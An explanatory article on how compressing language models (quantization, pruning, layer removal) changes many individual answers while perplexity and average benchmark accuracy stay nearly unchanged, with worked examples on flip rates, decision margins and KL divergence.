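# Why perplexity and average benchmark scores miss changes in compressed language models

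## What does compression change, and what do perplexity and accuracy measure?

A large language model predicts text by calculating with billions of stored numbers, called weights. Developers usually publish the weights at 16 bits each, in the BF16 or FP16 format. At that precision, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 15 GiB of memory, which is too much for most phones and many laptops. Compression makes a copy that needs less memory or runs faster but behaves slightly differently from the original. Engineers commonly accept the copy if its perplexity and average benchmark accuracy stay close to the original's. Perplexity summarizes how well a model predicts a sample of text, and benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. Both figures average over thousands of predictions, so they can stay the same even when many of those predictions change.

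### From a text to the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and "a" 0.02, and spread the remaining 0.06 over tens of thousands of other tokens.

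A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding still picks "Paris" if its probability falls from 0.92 to 0.85. But if the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny shift can swap their order, and the model then generates all later tokens from a different text.

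Evaluators often have a model predict each token of a finished text from the tokens before it, instead of generating its own text. This method is called teacher forcing. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that one run over the text yields the model's predictions at every position. Teacher forcing is especially useful for comparing two models, because both have the same preceding tokens at each position. In free generation, they might choose different tokens at the third position and be continuing different texts by the thirtieth. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses teacher forcing to compare 19 models with hundreds of compressed or otherwise altered copies of them.

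### What compression does to the numbers

The most common kind of compression is quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A simple rule for it appears in Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*. For a block of weights and a budget of N bits, the rule sets a step size Δ and rounds every weight w to a multiple of it:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}, \qquad Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

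Suppose the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, is −0.8, and N is 4. The step is then 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. A weight of 0.234 is 2.34 steps from zero, which rounds to 2. The file stores the integer 2, and the running model uses 0.2 instead of 0.234. A neighbouring weight of 0.27 becomes 0.3. Four bits allow only 16 integers, from −8 to 7, so every weight in the block is rounded to one of 16 values.

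*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) uses the standard approximation that rounding errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, where Δ is the grid step, with a mean near zero and a variance of Δ²/12. One more bit roughly halves the step and so cuts the variance to about a quarter. A single very large weight increases the step for its whole block, so practical formats use small blocks with a separate scale for each. Each rounding error has little effect alone, but every layer adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, and the errors that don't cancel pass through the later layers to the logits. As a result, the compressed model's output distribution is slightly different at practically every position.

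Several names recur in this field:

- **GPTQ** rounds the weights of a layer in turn and adjusts those still unrounded to offset the error. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, choose the adjustments to keep the layer's output on a small sample of text close to what it was.
- **AWQ** starts from the observation that a small share of the weights, up to about 1%, matters far more than the rest. It finds them by the size of the inputs they multiply, and scales them up before rounding so that their relative error shrinks.
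- **GGUF** is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. In Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K the digit is the nominal number of bits. Q8_0 stores one scale for every 32 weights. The K formats group 256 weights into a super-block with finer scales inside it, and the M marks a medium-sized variant.
- **FP8** and **NVFP4** are floating-point formats of 8 and 4 bits. Their grid is finer near zero and coarser further out. NVFP4, from the chip maker NVIDIA, adds a shared scale for every 16 values.

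The number in a format's name understates the bits stored per weight. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists 8.50 bits per weight for Q8_0, 4.89 for Q4_K_M and 3.16 for Q2_K. The extra bits come from the scales and, in the K formats, from parts of the model kept at higher precision. A label such as W4A16 means 4 bits for the weights and 16 for the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes from the text.

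Other methods remove parts of the model. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and layer removal deletes whole layers. Key-value cache quantization leaves the weights unchanged and rounds the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them.

### Perplexity

For a text of N tokens y₁ … y_N, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual token:

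$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

Take the text "Thank you very much" as four tokens, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| you | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| very | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| much | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The negative logs add up to 4.710. Their average is 1.178, and e to that power is about 3.25. On this text, the model does as well as one that spread its probability evenly over 3.25 tokens at every step. A perfect predictor would score 1. The sum depends only on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. At "very", that probability is 0.25, and how the model divided the other 0.75 doesn't affect the result.

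Perplexity also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Models with different vocabularies split the same text into different tokens, so their perplexities aren't comparable, though a compressed model normally keeps the original's vocabulary. Software has to split long documents into chunks, and the first tokens of a chunk are hard to predict because little text precedes them. Two perplexities are comparable only if they were measured on the same text with the same chunk length.

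Perplexity rises sharply when compression badly damages a model. When Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Doubling the most important 1% of channels before rounding, the idea behind AWQ, brought it down to 11.92. Researchers came to trust perplexity because of results like these, and Frantar and colleagues called it "a very stringent accuracy metric". It is much less clear that a small rise, or none, rules out changes that a user would notice.

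### Benchmark accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, and there are two main ways to determine its answer. The first, which generates no text, is to add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each multiple-choice option, given the question, and take the option with the highest total. This rule favors short options, because every extra token lowers the total. For example, if "Rome" scores −4 and "the city of Constantinople" scores −6, the rule selects "Rome". Dividing each score by the option's number of characters gives −1.0 and −0.23, so the longer option is selected instead. Many benchmarks use a correction like this. Others avoid the problem by listing the options in the question under the letters A to D and comparing only the probabilities of the four letters. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, works this way.

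Accuracy depends a good deal on the scoring method as well as the model. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC Challenge and obtained 50.1% by scoring the full text of the answers, but 72.4% with lettered options. A fair test of compression therefore has to use the same scoring method for the original and compressed models.

Whichever scoring method is used, each question contributes either 0 or 1. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, point out that during training, a steady rise in the correct answer's probability doesn't improve the score until that answer overtakes the others. Likewise, compression can lower the correct answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the score, as long as that answer still ranks first.

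The second way is to have the model write out its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model works through a solution, and a program extracts the final number by pattern matching and compares it with the answer key. This is closer to ordinary use, but the score depends on format as well as correctness, because a right answer counts as wrong if the program doesn't recognise its form.

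Kurt measured both perplexity and accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model above, averaging accuracy over five benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table shows some of the results alongside the sizes that llama.cpp lists.

| Format | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | GSM8K (%) | Mean of five benchmarks (%) |
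|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 7.32 | 77.63 | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 7.33 | 77.48 | 69.41 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 7.56 | 77.41 | 69.15 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 | 8.96 | 68.31 | 65.49 |

By the usual standard, Q3_K_S is noticeably worse than the original, and the other two are acceptable. Q4_K_M takes up less than a third of the original's space, while its perplexity is 3% higher and its mean accuracy is a third of a point lower.

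### Capability and distance

Kurt's result for the 5-bit format Q5_0 fits this standard less well, because its average score of 69.92% was slightly above the original's. Kurt warns that so small a gain may be noise, and rounding the weights is unlikely to improve a model. But some answers must have changed for the score to move, and the average doesn't show how many.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability measures from distance measures. A capability measure, such as perplexity or accuracy, scores one model against something outside it, such as a text or an answer key. A distance measure compares two models with each other. The flip rate, for instance, counts the questions whose score changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while KL divergence and total variation compare the two models' probabilities directly. Gains in one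 place offset losses in another on a capability measure, but a distance measure counts both as change.

Which kind is appropriate depends on what the supplier of the compressed version promises. Dutta and colleagues argue that compression aims to produce a cheaper drop-in replacement that mimics the original as closely as possible, not necessarily a more capable model. Someone who uses such a replacement relies on what people already know about the original: its test results, the prompts they tuned to it, and the requests it refuses. That knowledge applies to the replacement only as far as the two models behave alike. Felicio adds practical cases that require exact agreement, such as systems that store and reuse earlier outputs.

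Dutta and colleagues concede the main limits of this argument. If the intended use closely resembles the benchmark, accuracy may be enough. A large distance is only a warning, because the changed outputs may be just as good as the old ones. Someone still has to judge the outputs to find out whether the compressed model is worse.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues raised this concern about image classifiers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them class by class on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted by significantly more or less than the average did. Their threshold would flag about 50 classes by chance, so not all 170 shifts are real, but the excess is large. The images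 on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed were hard even for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images.

*Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined the same question in language models. It tested compressed copies of BERT, a Google model from 2018, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper's "label loyalty" measures how often a compressed model gives the same answer as the original, and "probability loyalty" measures how closely their probabilities match. One copy, pruned and then trained to imitate the original, had an accuracy of 84.2%, compared with the original's 84.5%. Its label loyalty was 93.3%, so it gave a different answer from the original on 6.7% of the sentence pairs, more than twenty times the gap in accuracy.

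## How can many answers change while accuracy stays the same?

In an invented example, an original model answers 600 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Its compressed version gets 30 (5%) of those 600 wrong. It also picks a different option on 60 (15%) of the 400 questions that the original got wrong, and half of these new picks are right. The compressed version therefore also scores 600 (600 − 30 + 30), even though 60 answers flipped between right and wrong, 30 in each direction. On another 30 questions, it moved from one wrong option to another, so the two models disagree on 90 questions, or 9% of the test.

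Assuming that half of the 60 changed wrong answers become right may seem too generous. With four options, a wrong answer can change to any of three others, only one of which is right. If one in three of the 60 new answers is right, the compressed version gains 20 questions instead of 30. Its accuracy drops from 60% to 59%, which many acceptance checks would allow, and 90 answers still change. The number of flips (changes from right to wrong or wrong to right) falls from 60 to 50, even though the compressed version is now less accurate.

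In general, let a be the original's accuracy, l the share of its right answers that the compressed version loses, c the share of its wrong answers that change, and h the share of those changes that land on the right option. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,c\,h - a\,l$$

$$\text{flip rate} = (1-a)\,c\,h + a\,l$$

$$\text{changed answers} = (1-a)\,c + a\,l$$

The change in accuracy is the number of answers gained minus the number lost, while the flip rate counts both, as *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026), a paper on quantizing models that process images, also points out. If accuracy falls by one point, at least 1% of the answers must have flipped. If accuracy stays the same, there may have been no flips or a great many, as long as the gains and losses were equal.

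### Flips in compressed chat models

Dutta and colleagues coined the term "flips". They worked mostly with the chat versions of Meta's Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 01.AI's Yi at 6 and 34 billion. They quantized these models with GPTQ and the bitsandbytes software library at both 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, and SmoothQuant at 8 bits. The seven main tests were MMLU, the easy and challenge sets of ARC, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

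In their summary of the results, Dutta and colleagues report that accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's under all six schemes, while flip rates reached 13.6%. Only 8-bit GPTQ, which leaves the activations at 16 bits, had almost no flips. Dutta and colleagues did not count changes from one wrong answer to another because, on tests where the model writes its answer, two models rarely produce the same wrong text. Counting these changes on multiple-choice tests would have raised the number of flips by 19% for HellaSwag and 43% for MMLU.

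Harder tests had more flips. The 4-bit mode of bitsandbytes flipped 8–16% of the answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, which is easier for the models. Larger models had fewer flips, though 3–8% of Llama-2-70B's answers still flipped at 4 bits. When the models had to write out their answers, the two bitsandbytes modes flipped 12–30% of them on GSM8K but 2–4% on TriviaQA, a trivia test on which the models get about 80% right. The length of GSM8K solutions probably also contributes to that gap, because a single changed token early in a long solution can alter everything after it.

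Removing parts of a model had a similar effect. When Dutta and colleagues deleted layers from the end of Llama-2-13B, its MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers deleted. They saw the same steady rise with Wanda, a pruning method. SliceGPT, which cuts rows and columns out of the weight matrices, caused many flips even when it removed very little.

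Dutta and colleagues tested whether these flips correspond to worse replies by having GPT-4 score replies out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Every compressed version of Llama-2-70B scored below the original's 7.43, from 7.23 for 8-bit GPTQ down to 6.80 for 4-bit GPTQ. They also read the replies. A 4-bit version whose MMLU accuracy was within 1% of the original's listed a book from 1954 when asked for books published after 1980. It also capitalized the second word of each sentence when told to start every sentence with an A.

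The MT-Bench scores are weaker evidence than the flip counts. Two compressed versions of Llama-2-13B scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's marking. Noise of that size could also explain small losses, such as the 0.2 points the 70B model lost under 8-bit GPTQ despite having almost no flips. It is a less likely explanation for the largest loss, about 0.6 points. Dutta and colleagues also acknowledge that their reading of the replies was subjective.

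Flips also appear at 8 bits when a test has enough questions. *Chinese Decision* (2026) introduces small models that choose among listed options, and compares their Q8_0 versions with the BF16 originals on 307,900 decisions. At each of the three model sizes, between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed in each direction, from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the total number correct stayed about the same. The 2-billion-parameter model's average score across tasks rose by 0.15 points after quantization because it got 28 more of the 4,300 legal decisions right. Not all of these changes are due to rounding, since switching the software that ran the largest model changed as many of its answers.

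Much the same happens in models that process images. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, quantized one such model to 4 bits and found 265 flips among 9,000 answers about pictures, with accuracy almost unchanged. The scores for "yes" and "no" shifted even when the answer stayed the same.

### Correctness agreement

Two models with equal accuracy may get nearly the same questions right, or quite different ones. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, measure the overlap with what they call correctness agreement, the share of all questions that both models answer correctly. If both models have accuracy α, the agreement can't exceed α, and it can't be lower than 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). At 60% accuracy it can therefore lie anywhere between 20% and 60%. The flip rate follows from it:

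$$\text{flip rate} = \text{Acc}_{\text{original}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{compressed}} - 2 \times \text{agreement}$$

In the invented example, both models answer the same 570 questions correctly, so the agreement is 57% and the flip rate is 60 + 60 − 114 = 6%. If two models that both score 60% had the lowest possible agreement, one would be right and the other wrong on 80% of the questions.

Rababah and colleagues applied the measure to four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each in eight GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2. On ARC, Llama-3.2-3B's agreement with its original was 57.3% at both Q8_0 and Q4_K, then fell to 55.2% at Q3_K and 50.2% at Q2_K. For the other three models, agreement also changed little between 8 and 4 bits and was lowest at 2 bits.

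The absolute figures may be less reliable. Compressing the original models to Q8_0, the mildest compression in the study, lowered the ARC accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 74.1% to 62.8% but raised that of Vicuna-7B from 59.4% to 69.9%. Accuracy then hardly changed between Q8_0 and Q4_K. In Kurt's measurements on a similar model, Q8_0 lowered scores by less than a tenth of a point on average, so rounding is unlikely to have caused changes this large. More likely, the original and compressed models were scored with different set-ups. If so, much of the disagreement comes from the set-up, and comparisons among the compressed formats are safer.

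Rababah and colleagues also subtract the best agreement they found, 68.2% for Mistral-7B at Q6_K, from 100% and treat the result, 31.8%, as a flip rate. That figure includes questions that both models got wrong. The formula above gives a flip rate of 15.4%.

The paper's most striking case is Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, where the original and the Q6_K version both scored 52% but the agreement was only 29.4%. That implies flips on 45% of the questions. Winogrande has two options per question, so 52% is barely better than guessing, and two models guessing independently would differ in correctness on about half the questions. Even without the doubt about the set-up, equal scores here would mean very little, because neither model showed much ability at the task.

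### Why do gains and losses nearly cancel?

A rough calculation suggests that accuracy should fall if compression changes answers at random. The original model usually has more right answers than wrong ones, so random changes would affect right answers more often. Any change to a right answer also makes it wrong, while on a question with four options, only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

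Dutta and colleagues explain the result by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. The small shifts that compression causes can swap the top two options only if they were already close, and they are close more often when the model is wrong. The table shows their average margins on MMLU and the shares of right and wrong answers that changed under the 4-bit mode of bitsandbytes.

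| Model | Margin when right | Margin when wrong | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8 | 19.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
| Yi-6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3 | 23.9 |
| Yi-34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0 | 19.4 |

Dutta and colleagues say that wrong answers change at least twice as often as right ones. This holds for 16 of the 25 model and scheme combinations they list, but for none of those with Llama-2-7B. Across all 25, the ratio ranges from about 1.5 to nearly 5.

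This difference alone doesn't make the number of right answers gained equal the number lost. At the rates for Llama-2-70B, on a 1,000-question test where the original gets 600 right, the compressed version would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If about a third of those 53 became right, it would gain 18 right answers and its accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. If about half did, it would gain 26 and its accuracy would fall by 0.4 points.

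Dutta and colleagues report that the share of changed wrong answers that become right is typically higher than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. When a model ranks a wrong option narrowly first, the right one is often second. On MMLU, they found 43 wrong-to-wrong changes for every 100 flips. If the flips divided evenly into 50 gains and 50 losses, then 50 of the 93 wrong answers that changed became right, or 54%, so the half in the invented example is realistic.

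*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes the same mechanism in quantized agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. When the top two options are nearly tied, rounding moves the second into first place. As a result, the agent mostly makes mistakes that the original made occasionally, but makes them more often, and only 0.18% of the failures were new.

The balance is easiest to see when there are only two options, because every wrong answer that changes becomes right. Reward models are an example. They score replies, and developers use the scores to train chat models or to pick the best of several replies. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *THE VULNERABILITY WINDOW*, quantized reward models to 4 bits by four methods and tested them on 2,985 pairs of replies from RewardBench, in which one reply is known to be better.

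One of these models, built on Llama-3.2-1B, preferred the better reply in 88.41% of the pairs. After quantization with NF4, a 4-bit format, it did so in 88.38%. Quantization changed 60 decisions from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. The original model got about 2,639 pairs right and 346 wrong, so quantization reversed 2.3% of its right decisions and 17% of its wrong ones.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same when compression corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. When a model has almost no preference between two answers, it is right about half the time, so reversing its choice corrects an error about as often as it introduces one. When the model has a clear preference, it is usually right, and a reversal mostly introduces an error. Mild compression reverses few choices other than the near-ties, but stronger compression starts to reverse clear preferences too, which lowers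 accuracy.

The other results of Shewale and colleagues fit this. In all 24 combinations of six models and four compression methods, the model lost more right decisions than it gained. The difference was small where few decisions changed. Under GPTQ, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 18 and gained 15. The difference was large where many changed. With simple rounding, the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 258 and gained 110, and its accuracy fell by 5 points. Losses and gains typically roughly cancel under mild compression, but they stop doing so as the damage grows.

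Most changes happen on questions where the original model gave its top option a low probability. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland found that a decision model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the test questions, and that these questions contained between 86% and 100% of the changed answers, depending on the format. Even so, the NVFP4 version changed 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the original gave a probability of at least 0.9.

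This pattern doesn't hold when the compression is faulty. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examines tools that convert models to 8 bits for use on phones and similar devices. One recipe flipped 3.65% of inputs and lowered accuracy by 0.06 points. Another flipped 47% and lowered accuracy by 38 points. A recipe that flips so many inputs inevitably changes some of the model's confident answers too. Something similar may have happened when Dutta and colleagues applied SmoothQuant to Yi-34B, where 36.4% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones changed.

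### Three accounts of how margins move

Researchers agree that near-ties flip most often, but they disagree about how compression changes the margins. Let m be the original model's margin, which is the score or log-probability of its chosen option minus that of the best alternative, and let m′ be the same option's margin after compression. The answer changes if m′ is negative.

**Additive noise.** Shewale and colleagues assume that compression adds a random error to the margin, so that m′ = m + ε. The error averages zero, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and doesn't depend on m. The probability of a flip is then

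$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. An exact tie flips half the time, a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and a margin of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time. The word "noise" needs a qualification, because the rounding is fixed and a given file has the same error on a given question every time. The assumption is that the errors look random when one compares many questions.

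Shewale and colleagues estimated σ from the changes in the margins, without using the flips. They call margins below 2σ the vulnerability window, and between 89% and 100% of the flips fell inside it. The window helps explain why small models are more fragile. In reward models built on Qwen3 with NF4 quantization, it contained 24.9% of decisions at 0.6 billion parameters and 7.0% at 8 billion.

The formula is less accurate at predicting the number of flips. It overestimated the rate in all 30 reward-model settings, typically by 20–45% of the true figure, and Shewale and colleagues don't have an explanation. They also tested chat models acting as judges, which read two replies and name the better one. The formula underestimated the rate for Qwen2.5-3B with simple rounding, predicting flips on 23.6% of the pairs when the actual figure was 37.6%. Many of these judges' flips had margins of 3σ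 to 5σ, where almost none would occur under a normal distribution.

The formula did better in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which concerns models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Its curve differed from the observed rate of token changes by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other. But σ was fitted to those same changes, so the test was easier to pass. The result for near-ties is more telling. Tokens with a margin below 0.1 changed 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected if the error has no preferred direction.

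Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization shrinks margins toward zero. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) summarizes the relation as roughly linear, m′ ≈ c·m + b, where m and m′ are the margins before and after quantization and c is usually below one. It says this relation predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), which also summarizes the proposal, adds that the size of the effect depends on the kind of decision. *HiFA4* (2026), which describes a way to run part of a model's computation in 4 bits, offers some support. It found that quantization narrowed the margins even on questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answered correctly.

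Khan and Tiwari tested the linear relation on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options. When they rounded its weights, c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so there was almost no shrinkage. But b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the scatter around the line grew. Wide and narrow margins fell by about the same amount on average. A line fitted to half of the questions predicted the rate of changed answers on the other half to within 1.3 percentage points.

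One formula can express all three accounts. If c is positive and the remaining error is normal with standard deviation σ, the probability that an answer changes is Φ(−(c·m + b)/σ). The table compares the accounts using invented values, with σ = 1 throughout.

| Original margin | Noise only (c = 1, b = 0) | With shrinkage (c = 0.8, b = 0) | With a downward shift (c = 1, b = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
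| 0 | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Shrinkage without noise changes no answers, because multiplying a positive margin by 0.8 leaves it positive. When there is noise, shrinkage makes answers more likely to flip, just as a larger σ would. Khan and Tiwari saw nearly pure shrinkage when they deleted the top eight layers of Laya. Its margins shrank to about a ninth of their former size (c = 0.11), yet only 2.4% of its decisions changed. The fitted line had predicted 11.6%, so the formula isn't reliable for layer deletion. The fact that shrinkage flips answers only when there is noise also explains why Shewale and colleagues found that margins contracted in their reward models, but that allowing for the contraction didn't improve their predictions of which decisions would flip.

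Near-ties, where the margin is close to zero, help distinguish noise from a downward shift. If there is no shift, about half of them should change, as in the diffusion models. Felicio looked at the direction of movement and found a similar result in 372 compressed or otherwise altered copies of language models, where typically 50.4% of near-tie margins moved down. This is evidence against a general downward shift but not against shrinkage, which hardly moves margins this small.

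The two studies may disagree partly because they measured the margin differently. Felicio followed the same two tokens before and after compression, while Khan and Tiwari compared the original model's choice with whichever other option scored best. When compression adds random errors to the scores of several alternatives, the highest-scoring one tends to be one whose error raised its score, so the measured margin falls on average even if the errors average zero. This could explain some of the shift in Laya, though nobody seems to have checked how much. Laya is also a single small model, and most of its test questions were synthetic.

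Some evidence suggests that rounding error isn't random in every respect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* reports an experiment on small chat models in which reversing the sign of the actual rounding error also reversed its estimated effect on behaviour. Scaling the error up or down changed behaviour nearly in proportion. Errors that cancel out over a broad test can therefore still shift one kind of answer in a consistent direction.

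### When is the total enough?

For some uses, flips don't matter if the score stays the same. Suppose a company wants to sort an archive of documents once, its test questions are a fair sample of those documents, and all mistakes are equally serious. The company has no reason to care if compression introduces errors on 30 documents and corrects errors on 30 others.

Shewale and colleagues distinguish changes in a model's output, which they call churn, from damage. They had reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Depending on the model and the method, quantization changed the chosen solution for 14.6–65.7% of the problems but the final answer for only 2.6–9.6%, because many solutions reach the same answer. A user who wants the answer would seldom notice the change, but a developer who trains another model on the chosen solutions would be using substantially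 different text.

Compression can change many more answers when the real questions differ from the test questions. Khan and Tiwari found that rounding Laya's weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those it was trained on, but 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. Laya was close to guessing on the benchmark questions, where its median margin was 0.7, compared with 5.7 on familiar questions. Its benchmark accuracy barely changed because 52 of the 171 changed decisions went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and the other 71 were wrong both times. Testing only familiar questions would have missed most of the instability, and comparing only accuracy would have missed it on both sets.

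Deliberately misleading inputs can also cause more right-to-wrong changes than wrong-to-right ones. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. Among models below 8 billion parameters in one family, simple rounding turned 146 right choices wrong and only 54 wrong choices right. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no clear effect, and in a second family, NF4 turned more wrong choices right than right choices wrong.

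The total is also a poor guide when some mistakes do more harm than others, or when people rely on particular answers. If a system that checks prescriptions stops warning about a dangerous drug combination, a newly correct answer about tablet sizes doesn't make up for it. *Chinese Decision* advises anyone whose software acts on a model's probabilities to test the exact file they will use.

The flip rate alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't show which model is better. If a compressed model loses 30 correct answers and gains 30 others on a 1,000-question test, its flip rate is 6% and its accuracy is unchanged. If it loses 50 and gains 10, the flip rate is still 6%, but accuracy falls by 4 points.

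## Why can perplexity stay level while outputs change?

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text, so a model can get worse at predicting some tokens and make up for it on others. Suppose a text has two tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the compressed model gives them 0.25 and 0.4. The product is 0.1 in both cases, so both models have a perplexity of 3.16 (one over the square root of 0.1). Dutta and colleagues point out that the same kind of cancellation keeps accuracy steady.

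A serious error in a long text may barely raise perplexity, even when no other predictions improve to offset it. Suppose compression lowers the probability of one correct date token from 0.9 to 0.001 in a text of 10,000 tokens and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. The negative log-probability of that token rises by 6.8, but the average over the text rises by only 0.00068, so perplexity goes up by less than 0.1%.

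Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove an extreme version of this for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their proof is about copying strings of zeros and ones. If a model copies some string correctly and with near certainty at every length, then beyond a certain length there must be another string that it copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on that string is close to zero. In their experiments, the first string was all zeros and the second differed only in its last digit. The proof concerns a single model's errors, not compression, and they say it relies mainly on averaging.

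Because perplexity uses only the probability of the actual next token, it also misses any changes among the other tokens. In this invented example, the text reads "The meeting is on Friday", and the models are predicting the last word:

| Next token | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Friday (actual) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Monday | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All others | 0.15 | 0.15 |

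Both models get the same score for this token. But a fifth of the probability has shifted among the other tokens, so greedy decoding now produces "Tuesday" instead of "Monday".

### How perplexity is related to KL divergence

KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account. If p is the original's next-token distribution and q the compressed version's, it is the average log-ratio of the two, weighted by the original's probabilities:

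$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the example above, "Monday" contributes 0.40 × ln 2 and "Tuesday" contributes −0.20 × ln 2, for a total of 0.139 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

When the next token is y, compression raises its negative log-probability by ln p(y) − ln q(y). If the text is a sample of the original model's own writing, token y comes up with probability p(y), so the expected rise is exactly the sum above. Over a whole text of this kind, the expected rise in log-perplexity therefore equals the mean KL divergence. Kong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *A KL Lens on Quantization*, write this as

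$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{compressed}} = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{original}} \times \exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}})$$

Evaluators normally measure perplexity on text that people wrote, though. If people choose the next token with probabilities r(y), the expected change is

$$\sum_y r(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)$$

The change in log perplexity is the difference between the two models' distances from the human text, and it can be negative. Suppose people continue a phrase with one word 80% of the time and another 20%, while the original model gives the two words 60% and 40%. If compression changes the model's probabilities to 70% and 30%, the KL divergence between the models is 0.023, and perplexity falls by about 6%. If compression changes them to 50% each, the KL divergence is similar, at 0.020, but perplexity rises by 11%.

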